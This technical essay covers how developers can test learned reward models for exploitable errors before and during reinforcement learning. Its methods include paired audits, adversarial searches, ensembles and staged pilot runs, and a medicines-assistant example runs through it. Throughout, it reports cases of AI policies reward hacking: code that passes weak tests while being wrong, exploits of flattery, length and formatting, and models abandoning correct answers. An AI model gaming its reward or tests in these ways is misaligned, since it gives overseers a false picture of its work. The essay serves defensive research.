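Prompts are the part of the application domain that a developer controls most directly. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Suppose one group of prompts makes up 5 percent of the reward model's data but half of the policy's training prompts. The prompt coefficient is then about 2.3, which makes the error bound 2.3 times as high even before the policy changes. Using the same mix of prompts for the reward model and the policy reduces that coefficient to 1.

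To train its Nemotron-Cascade language models, NVIDIA fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to 82,000 preference pairs (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). The team found that prompts unlike those in the preference data often made policy training unstable or even caused it to collapse, because the reward model's scores became inaccurate. They therefore trained the policy only on a subset of the prompts in the preference data.

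They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where the reward model was less reliable than programs that check answers. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on a mathematics competition fell by 2 percent. Those subjects had their own later training stages, which used answer-checking programs to provide the reward.

The restricted run had no KL penalty and lasted about 800 steps. The policies improved on nearly every benchmark, including the mathematics and programming tests. The exception was a test of following precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of words, on which one policy with 8 billion parameters fell from 66.3 to 45.5 percent. According to the developers, the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions, and some training prompts resembled those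 in the test. Training on a prompt could therefore still cause problems even if the prompt was in the reward model's data.

Fitting a reward model to a group of prompts doesn't show that it judges responses to them accurately. A developer could therefore apply the restriction more strictly by setting aside some prompts from each group, having experts judge new responses to them, and training the policy only on groups where the reward model agrees well with the experts. For the medicines assistant, that might mean training on questions about side effects but leaving out questions about drug interactions until pharmacists have judged enough answers to them.

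Restricting the prompts does not restrict the responses. Nemotron-Cascade had to add a separate penalty for answers that mixed languages. Responses cut off by the length limit usually got low scores, which Nemotron-Cascade attributes to the reward model never having seen unfinished text. These low scores helped by teaching the policies to be brief, but a reward model could just as easily have overrated something it had never seen. The false-citation example uses the same prompts throughout, so its prompt coefficient is 1 and all of the 68.8 comes from the responses.

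To follow the responses, a developer can collect new judgements as the policy changes and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the developer divides a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and fits a new reward model before each, the total gain becomes

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d \ln k$$

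The last term, the extra gain, grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that every new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$ and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

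## How can wrongly high ratings be found before training?

Pharmacists who check 2,000 random answers would probably miss a false citation that appears once in 10,000 answers. A developer who suspects that the reward model overrates false citations can check much faster by adding them to ordinary answers and seeing whether the scores rise. Deliberate searches like this one look for overrated responses while the reward model stays fixed. In some of them, the developer trains a policy only to find such responses, then discards it.

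### Changing one feature at a time

In a paired audit, the developer changes one feature of a response and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Unlike in a rewording test, the developer can add a trait that should not raise the score, such as a confident tone.

Comparing each response with its own altered copy removes most of the variation between prompts, so even a small audit can be informative. Suppose adding a false citation raises the score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across pairs. With 20 pairs, the standard error of the average increase is $0.8/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.18 points, so the effect would be easy to detect. The developer can also add real, relevant citations to the same answers. If these raise the score as much as the false ones do, the reward model is not distinguishing between them.

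Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested an open reward model with 435 million parameters by having a small language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a preference dataset, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. They then analysed the responses whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with people's choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Positive tone was the only trait with a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 12 to 13 percent when rewriting made the preferred response less positive or the rejected one more positive.

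Each rewrite could change several traits at once, so Revel and colleagues had to separate the traits' effects statistically. Other paired audits have the same problem. An edit that makes an answer more confident may also make it shorter or less accurate, so someone should read a sample of the edited pairs.

### Which traits raise the score?

A paired audit requires a suspect. Feature analysis can screen many traits at once, using responses that already exist. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two intended ones, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the equation

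$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_x$ is a constant for each prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is what the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_k$ estimates how many points feature $k$ adds when the other features stay the same.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points, whereas it had subtracted 0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model that had not yet been trained on this dataset. Eloquence added 0.81 points, down from 1.40 in the earlier version. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.81 predicts that raters will prefer the more eloquent of two otherwise similar responses 69 percent of the time. That may be right, since people like good writing too. To check, a developer could fit the same equation to expert ratings and look for features that add much more to the reward model's scores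 than to the experts' ratings.

In 26 percent of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected, although it had trained on this dataset. Some of these human labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, but on only 34 percent of those that both ranked wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share a bias. New human judgements of those pairs would help to determine which explanation is right.

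Feature analysis can't find a trait that nobody has listed, and Revel and colleagues had no systematic way to identify new ones. Some of their labels also changed when a different language model assigned them. The analysis can still miss a listed trait if it is rare, because the sample may contain no examples of it. When two traits usually occur together, such as length and completeness, the equation may attribute the effect of one to the other. A paired audit can then test the suspicious traits separately.

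### Scoring every short answer

For very short responses, a developer can check every possible one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, including word fragments, computer code and emoji.

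Of two reward models from the same developer, one ranked "LOVE" first and put violent words and slurs at the bottom, while the other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples in training data.

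To look for overrated answers, one study compared reward models' rankings with human rankings from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.29 between reward models and people, and 0.55 between one reward model and another. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the reward models placed it substantially higher. One reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. The site's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, so a discrepancy is a reason to test further but does not prove an error.

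Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as answers get longer, so Christian and colleagues used a program that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score. On one reward model, the best single token scored 4.6, but the program found a three-token answer, just the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks, that scored 9.4. Many high-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical, so a policy that starts out writing fluent text might never produce them. Christian and colleagues did not test how such scoring errors affect a trained policy.

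### Training a policy to find errors

A language model can search among complete, mostly fluent answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy for this purpose. Its reward was

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

where $r_1$ is the reward model under test, $r_2$ is a second reward model, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. The policy earned this reward only if $r_1$ scored its answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. It therefore learned to write answers that the first reward model liked and the second thought were terrible.

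The team tested three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. They confirmed that the worse answer had received the higher score in 100 percent of cases for the smallest model, 83 percent for the middle one and 79 percent for the largest. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary policy for too long against the same reward models, the figures were 18 to 24 percent. Each reward model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

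The choice of judge made a large difference. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people confirmed 83 percent of the errors, one language-model judge confirmed 71 percent, and another confirmed only 24 percent. A developer who relied on the second language-model judge would have thought the reward model much safer than it was.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected responses, refitted the reward model and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Adding many more examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Its main weakness is that it can miss answers that both reward models overrate.

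In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for wrongly high ratings without a second reward model. They train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model, and an "Auditor" to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker gets a higher reward if the Auditor classifies its answers as genuine, so it has to keep finding new exploits.

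In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all rated highly, the reward model gave the two groups nearly equal average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average 0.89 probability of being genuine and the exploitative ones 0.21. Its error rates were between 4 and 9 percent, depending on the kind of exploit. But an Auditor trained on flattery or excessive length was only slightly better than chance at recognizing code written to cheat a test, so it may not recognize a new kind of exploit.

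Half of the responses in that test were exploits. Among ordinary responses, where exploits are rarer, a larger share of an Auditor's flags would be wrong. For example, if one response in 10,000 is an exploit, an Auditor that catches 93 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine responses will be correct in only about one flag in 540. An Auditor is therefore more useful for sorting a searcher's output than for screening the reference policy's answers. It also needs access to the reward model's internals, and it may miss faults that come from the preference data itself, such as a labelling team's preference for responses with false citations.

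### When several reward models disagree

Bukharin and colleagues' search used a second reward model to check the first. An ensemble extends this idea to a group of reward models that all score the same response. If one model makes an unusual error, its score will differ from the others' scores, which warns the developer without any new human labels.

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and treated a larger reward model's scores as correct. They tried two cautious ways to combine the five scores, either taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With either rule, best-of-N showed no overoptimization up to N = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A plain average did not prevent overoptimization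 when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less favourable results with data from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two built on different pretrained models usually disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles worked better when they combined different pretrained models. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N selection with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 85 percent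 for a single reward model.

Even the better ensembles rewarded five undesirable changes in the outputs. The share of helpful-assistant answers in list form rose from 8 percent in the preference data to roughly 50 percent. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem.

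Reward models that share training data tend to share errors because they learn the same shortcuts. For example, if the preferred answers in the data are usually a little longer, every model may learn to reward length. Changing the random seed mostly affects close decisions. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment were random, which may explain its better results.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. If five reward models all give an answer 2 points, it may be worth 2 points, or it may be worth nothing and all five may overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs an outside judgement. They also show how correlation reduces the benefit of adding members. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation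 of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent reward models. With a correlation of 0.42, five reward models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth less than 2.4.

A correlation of 0.42 between judges' errors is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that average on RewardBench among leading language-model judges from different companies. Judges from Google's Gemini family had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but their agreement may be weaker evidence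 that a rating is correct than it seems.

High disagreement can also be hard to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same responses differently, with an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because only the gaps between scores for different responses to the same prompt matter. Checking whether the reward models agree on those gaps is safer.

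Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the responses their search produced (−0.70). Unusually high disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask people to check a response, but small differences in disagreement mean little.

Ensembles give only partial protection. Beigi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter policy stood by correct answers. It failed 34 percent of the time before training and 68 percent after training against a single reward model. The failure rate after training was 50 percent with an ensemble's average as the reward, and 36 percent when the Auditor was used to lower suspicious rewards. A developer who uses an ensemble should also have experts check some responses that all its members score highly.

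### What does a failed search prove?

If someone checks every response in a set and finds no wrongly high ratings, the set contains none, provided that the checker can recognize them. A partial search that finds none suggests only that the same searcher is unlikely to find any with the same budget.

If a searcher makes 10,000 independent attempts and finds no overrated response, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the searcher's success rate is below 0.03 percent. If the trained policy writes such responses at most $c$ times as often as the searcher, the limit for the policy is $c$ times as high. In the false-citation example, training made the flaw about 6,900 times as common. If the reference policy had been the searcher, the limit for the trained policy would have been 207 percent, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100 percent.

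A more capable model can find many more wrongly high ratings, at least from program graders. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models tried to write code that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 in three runs. A developer who had tested only with the older model would have missed at least 17 faulty tasks.

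Repeating a search with the same model can show how much that model has left to find. Sonnet 5.5's three runs exposed 35 different tasks: 21 in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. The formula ecologists use to estimate how many species their surveys have missed gives $\frac{2}{3} \times 6^2/(2 \times 8)$, or about 1.5 more tasks. Another run with the same model would therefore add little, but the estimate doesn't apply to a stronger model.

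Different methods also find different faults. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks, looking for ways to pass with a wrong answer, and it found none. But when he damaged correct answers in known ways, 5 of 40 graders accepted some of the damaged versions. The agent had already tested four of those five graders without finding a fault. One of the five checked little more than the number of rows in a table and accepted a table with key results missing.

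A developer can test whoever or whatever is searching for wrongly high ratings by planting a fault. For example, the developer can fit a copy of the reward model to data in which answers with false citations always win, then see whether the searcher discovers this without a hint. If the searcher misses several planted faults, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that none exist. Finding the planted faults is only limited evidence that it would find natural ones, which may be harder to find. The searcher should also be at least as capable as the policy that will be trained against the reward model.

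### Keeping a record of the search

A report that "red-teaming found no major problems" is hard to evaluate. The developer should name the searcher and its version, and state whether it could see the scores, the reward model's internals or a correct answer. The record should also give the number of attempts, the computing time, the number of runs and the people who confirmed the finds. Results belong in separate rows for each class of error, as in this example for the medicines assistant. **All the figures are invented.**

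| Class of overrated response | Confirmed finds in 5,000 attempts | Repair | Confirmed finds in 5,000 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | 140 | Added 500 corrected pairs | 4 |
| Confident guess about an interaction | 65 | Added 300 corrected pairs | 48 |
| Repeats the question at length | 20 | None yet | Not retested |
| Wrong dose in a fluent answer | 0 | None needed so far | Not retested |

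The second row shows that the repair mostly failed, which a single total could hide. The zero in the last row applies only to this searcher and budget.

People need to check suspected exploits because a strange answer with a high score may still be good. In Rajan's study, when the searcher had no access to the correct solution, 31 percent of its supposed exploits turned out to be that solution. Repairs also need to be checked. A language-model judge rated 7 of 8 faulty tasks as fixed by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

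A retest needs new prompts and a new search, since a repaired reward model may have learned only to reject the examples it was shown. Even after such a retest, the policy may learn to exploit other errors during training. Beigi and colleagues refitted a reward model on the Hacker's answers and trained the 8-billion-parameter policy against it. On the test of standing by correct answers, the policy then failed 43 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when trained without the repair and 34 percent before training.

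## What can a small, staged training run show?

The most direct way to learn which of a reward model's errors the real policy will exploit is a pilot run, because a search for overrated responses cannot show this. In a pilot run, the developer optimizes a policy against the reward for a short time, then stops and has people judge its responses. They keep this policy away from users and outside systems and never release it. Because the judges see responses that optimization has produced, this is the closest thing a reward model has to a validation experiment in the application domain.

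### Comparing predicted and actual improvement

Aircraft designers have long faced a similar choice about how far to trust a cheap model. An accurate simulation of a wing may be too slow to run for every candidate design, so engineers optimize against a rough approximation and check the result with the accurate one. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization*, give a rule for how much optimization to do between checks. After each step, the engineer calculates

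$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{improvement predicted by the cheap model}}$$

The engineer uses this ratio to set the maximum size of the next step. If the ratio is above about 0.75, the engineer raises the limit. If it is below about 0.10, the engineer lowers the limit, and otherwise the limit stays the same. If the design has not improved at all, the engineer also discards the step and returns to the previous design.

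To apply the rule to a reward, the developer pairs each of the new policy's answers with one from the reference policy. The reward model scores both, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability that the new policy's answer is preferred. The average of these probabilities is the new policy's predicted win rate. People then judge the same pairs. The figures in this example are invented.

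| Stage | Predicted win rate | Win rate from people | Predicted added gain | Actual added gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 20 points | 12 points | 0.6 | Keep the same step size |
| 2 | 80% | 61% | 10 points | −1 point | −0.1 | Stop and return to the stage 1 policy |

The ratio shows that the latest round of optimization achieved nothing. A developer who looked only at the 61 percent might miss this and continue, because the policy still beats the reference policy after stage 2.

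At this point, stopping to find the cause is safer than trying a shorter step, as an engineer would. The engineer's method requires the cheap model to match the accurate one in value and slope at the current design, so a short enough step in the predicted direction always helps. A frozen reward model offers no such guarantee. At the end of stage 1, it may already favour changes that people dislike, and smaller changes of the same kind would still be harmful.

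The ratio is also noisy. With 400 pairs, a win rate of 62 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the first ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84. The difference between the two stages has a margin of about 7 points, so stage 2 might have helped. Comparing the two new policies directly is more informative. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's figures imply that people would choose the stage 2 answer in 63 percent of such pairs, whereas people's own figures imply 49 percent. With 400 direct comparisons, a result of 49 percent would rule out 63 percent but not a small improvement. The developer can decide in advance that, in such cases, training continues only if there is evidence of a gain.

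### Designing the run

A pilot for the medicines assistant might follow the plan below. **The figures are illustrative.**

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Reward | One frozen version, with the weights planned for the full run |
| Policy and training method | The same starting policy, prompts, learning rate and number of responses per prompt as in the full run |
| Stages | First pause at 1 nat from the reference policy; the ratio sets each later limit, up to 10 nats; also pause every 100 steps |
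| Judgements | 400 new pairs at each pause; pharmacists do not know which policy wrote which answer or how the reward model scored it |
| A different kind of evaluator | Consumers read an answer, then state the correct dose |
| Stop if | Direct comparison with the previous stage does not show a gain, or wrong doses, missing warnings or false citations become more common |

The reward must stay frozen because changing it mid-run would make the stages impossible to compare. The run pauses every 100 steps because a policy can change in important ways without moving far in KL. The consumers' test matters because pharmacists may share a bias with the people who labelled the training data.

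A team needs to set its stopping rules before the first result, because after watching the reward rise for a week it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The reward curve gives little reason to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with their weaker checker, the training reward ended at or near its highest. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

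Between pauses, a signal that requires no outside judge can help. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure closely followed the scores from their panel of stronger judges and peaked within 100 steps of them. It only works for rewards with a written rubric.

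### When success and a failure rise together

A robot's success rate can rise during training while a particular failure also becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17 percent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14 percent. Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When they used the simulator's record of success as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

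They then tested the policies on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8 percent of trials before training, in 24 percent after training against Robometer, and in 10 percent after training on the simulator's record.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and those are easy to score. Compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54 percent of the time.

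The $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from earlier explains why both outcomes grew. Let $p_c$ be the share of outcomes of type $c$, $\bar r_c$ their average score and $\bar r$ the average over all outcomes. When optimization is just beginning,

$$\frac{d \ln p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r$$

so any outcome that scores above average becomes more common. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The two outcomes should therefore grow at similar relative rates, since both replace attempts that scored low. A reward model can rank success first and still teach the failure.

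This calculation needs only the starting policy's behaviour, so a developer can do it before the pilot. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy 120 to 512 times, where a training run would have required 5,040 attempts, then labelled each outcome and compared the average scores. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether the failure would become more common, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, where the robot chose between two cubes by position, they compared wrong stacks with correct ones, because one could become more common only if the other became less common. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the one arrangement they had flagged and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

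For the medicines assistant, pharmacists could sort several hundred of the reference policy's answers into types, such as correct, wrong dose and missing warning. The developer would then compare each answer's score with the average score for that prompt. If answers with a missing warning score above average, training will probably produce more of them. Rare faults, such as the false citation, still require a paired audit.

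Wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so a smaller KL budget would only have slowed the increase. Luo and colleagues repaired the reward instead. Before scoring an attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place and redrew the images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Successes then rose by 14.1 points without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

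### Do the scores stay accurate as the policy changes?

A pilot can also test whether the reward model's probabilities still match actual outcomes as a policy trains against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes such a test of a judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. The researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using about 1,000 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps. They checked each of the policy's 25,600 answers against an answer key that played no part in the reward.

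The judge's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model in the usual way. The better-calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the difference between the two stayed about the same throughout the run.

The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8 percent for one trained on random rewards. A random-reward run is a useful control in any pilot because some language models improve under almost any reinforcement learning, and the run shows how much of the gain is unrelated to the reward.

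Changing the prompts caused more trouble than changing the policy. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy usually failed, the judge's stated probability that an answer was correct averaged 28 percent, but only 17 percent of answers were correct. A pilot on easy prompts would have missed this, so a pilot should use the same mix of difficulty as the full run. Their employer built the judge, and they trained only one policy per reward, so the favourable results need repeating elsewhere. Mathematics problems also have an answer key, whereas a similar test for advice about medicines would require pharmacists to judge new answers at every stage.

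### Where to spend a limited number of careful checks

Pharmacists' time is limited, and some answers are more worth checking than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this with programming tasks in which a weak test could be cheated and a strong test could not. For each task, the policy wrote a group of 16 programs. Training compared the programs within each group, so a cheating program gained most when few others passed. If $k$ of the $K$ programs pass the weak test and the rest get the same lower reward, the training signal for each passing program is

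$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

With $K = 16$, a program gets a signal of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.56 if it is one of twelve that pass. Checking the lone passing program is therefore worth several times as much as checking one of the twelve.

Li and colleagues applied the strong test to a third of the passing programs, starting with the groups that had the fewest passing programs. If a program was caught cheating, its reward was set as far below that of an ordinary failure as it had been above it. Cheating fell from about a quarter of programs to almost none in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36 to 52 percent of programs were cheating by the end. The targeted method also used about half as many checks, because fewer programs passed by cheating and so there were fewer to check. Cheating persisted when they checked only a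 tenth of passing programs.

These checks changed the reward during training, so they cannot be used unaltered in a pilot where the reward is frozen. But a developer can use the same idea to choose which answers experts read. With a learned reward, good candidates are answers that score far above the others to the same prompt, because training will reinforce those most strongly.

A developer can't use targeted checks to estimate how common a fault is. Early in Li and colleagues' runs, 55 to 63 percent of their targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44 to 46 percent when they chose groups at random. At each stage, a developer therefore needs a random sample to measure the win rate and the frequency of faults, and a targeted sample to find new faults. This assumes that the expert check is reliable.

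### Refitting the reward between stages

When a stage fails, the developer can collect judgements of the new policy's answers and refit the reward model. Alexandrov and colleagues similarly suggest switching to a better approximation when the current one predicts badly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of refitting, with a large reward model in place of human labellers. The small reward models' scores moved closer to the large model's with each round, although most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best method fitted each new reward model to the data from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. This is a reason to save the starting policy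 and go back to it after a failed stage. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so larger ones may recover more easily.

Refitting can also make an error harder to correct. As Casper and colleagues explain, the policy determines which responses people see. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, and features that it underrates disappear, so people may have no good alternative to choose. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. Keeping the reference policy's answers in every comparison set would preserve at least some alternatives.

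*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) treats refitting the whole reward model at every round as too resource-intensive, so it updates only a small component that takes the policy's internal activity as input. Whichever method the developer uses, a refitted reward is a new model, and results from earlier stages provide little evidence about it, so it needs its own pilot with judgements not used in the refitting.

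### Does the result depend on the optimizer?

Casper and colleagues object to judging a reward by optimizing it, because the result depends on many training choices, such as the algorithm, the amount of computing and the design of the policy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) supports this objection. It recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, and noted when at least half of a policy's programs exploited one. The same starting policy reached that point at very different times depending on the learning rate, prompt order and number of responses per prompt. Generating more responses per prompt could make this happen sooner. Runs using four prompt orders chosen to delay exploitation reached that point 97 percent later, on average, than runs using four ordinary ones.

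Repeated runs of the same recipe also varied. Using five runs to predict the median time in five further runs gave an average error of 24 percent. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it predicted the median for a model with 4 billion parameters to within 11 percent. The simulator can only predict the spread of exploits that a program already detects, so it would not help with an unknown fault in a reward model.

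A pilot therefore tests a reward together with one training recipe, the combination described in the context-of-use statement. If the developer later doubles the number of responses per prompt or sorts the prompts by difficulty, the pilot's result no longer applies. If the budget allows, two or three runs with different random seeds will show how much the result varies by chance.

Casper and colleagues also object that the pilot's judges may make the same mistakes as the reward model, since human approval is used both to train the reward and to evaluate the policy. Using an evaluator that doesn't rely on human approval partly answers this. Luo and colleagues used the state of the simulator, which Robometer never saw, and Agnihotri and Kapoor used an answer key. For the medicines assistant, doses and listed interactions can similarly be checked against an independent record. The objection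 still applies to judgments of tact, which have no such record.

### Can a weak policy stand in for a strong one?

A developer may want to save money by running the pilot on a small model or for a short time, but a short run can mislead. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model on incomplete tests that it could cheat. A pilot that ended near step 100 would have looked promising, because the model's success rate on the complete tests had risen to 49 percent. With further training, that rate fell to 12 percent, while the model's score on the incomplete tests reached 86 percent.

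At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a finished program and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model's understanding of how to fool the tests improved before cheating became common, and that understanding predicted how much cheating would follow. A developer could ask similar questions at each pause, although a model's answers may not always show what it has learned.

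Pilot runs with small models can also mislead. Beigi and colleagues began their study after noticing that larger models had started to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them, which a small pilot policy may never do. But Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same growth in wrongly credited criteria with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding agents had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the strongest still had one. Whether greater capability increases or reduces exploitation seems to depend on whether honest success or the exploit is harder for the policy.

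A small pilot that fails is useful because it exposes a fault with little compute, but a success is only weak evidence about a larger policy. The final pilot should therefore use the actual starting policy. Its result applies to the full run only up to the KL divergence and number of steps that the pilot reached. If the full run has to go further, the developer should keep pausing to collect new judgements and apply the same stopping rules.

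## How much evidence is enough, and who decides?

When the tests and the pilot are finished, someone has to decide whether the full training run may start. The results will rarely all agree. There seems to be no established standard for making this decision for a learned reward, so most of the protocol below is an adaptation.

The closest existing protocol is for safety judges, models that estimate the probability that a response is harmful. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, test such a judge in four stages before relying on it as a reward:

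1. They freeze the judge's question and find the lowest confidence level above which it is right at least 95 percent of the time on 100 labelled items.
2. They compare its verdicts with human labels on existing responses.
3. They train a policy against it and measure whether harmful responses that the judge confidently calls safe become more common.
4. If the change is unclear, two people label a sample of the final responses.

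Lee and colleagues chose only the first criterion in advance and based the others on their results, so those still need to be tested on a new judge.

### The protocol as a document

A reward meant to measure helpfulness needs a broader record, because people disagree more about what it should measure. A team could fill in these ten parts.

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The quality rewarded, the policy, the prompts, the amount of optimization, the other safeguards and the resulting model risk |
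| Verification record | Each test of the data, code and combined reward, with the faults found and fixed |
| Referent quality | Who judged the responses, with how much time and which sources, and how often they agreed |
| Held-out agreement | Accuracy and calibration for each important behaviour, with margins of error |
| Map of the validation domain | The prompt groups, languages and KL distances that have enough judgements, and those that do not |
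| Search results | The searcher, its budget, the confirmed finds of each type and the retests |
| Pilot results | Predicted and actual gains at each stage, and any faults that became more common |
| Known gaps | Everything untested, and every missed target |
| Decision | Who decided, what they approved, their reasons and any dissent |
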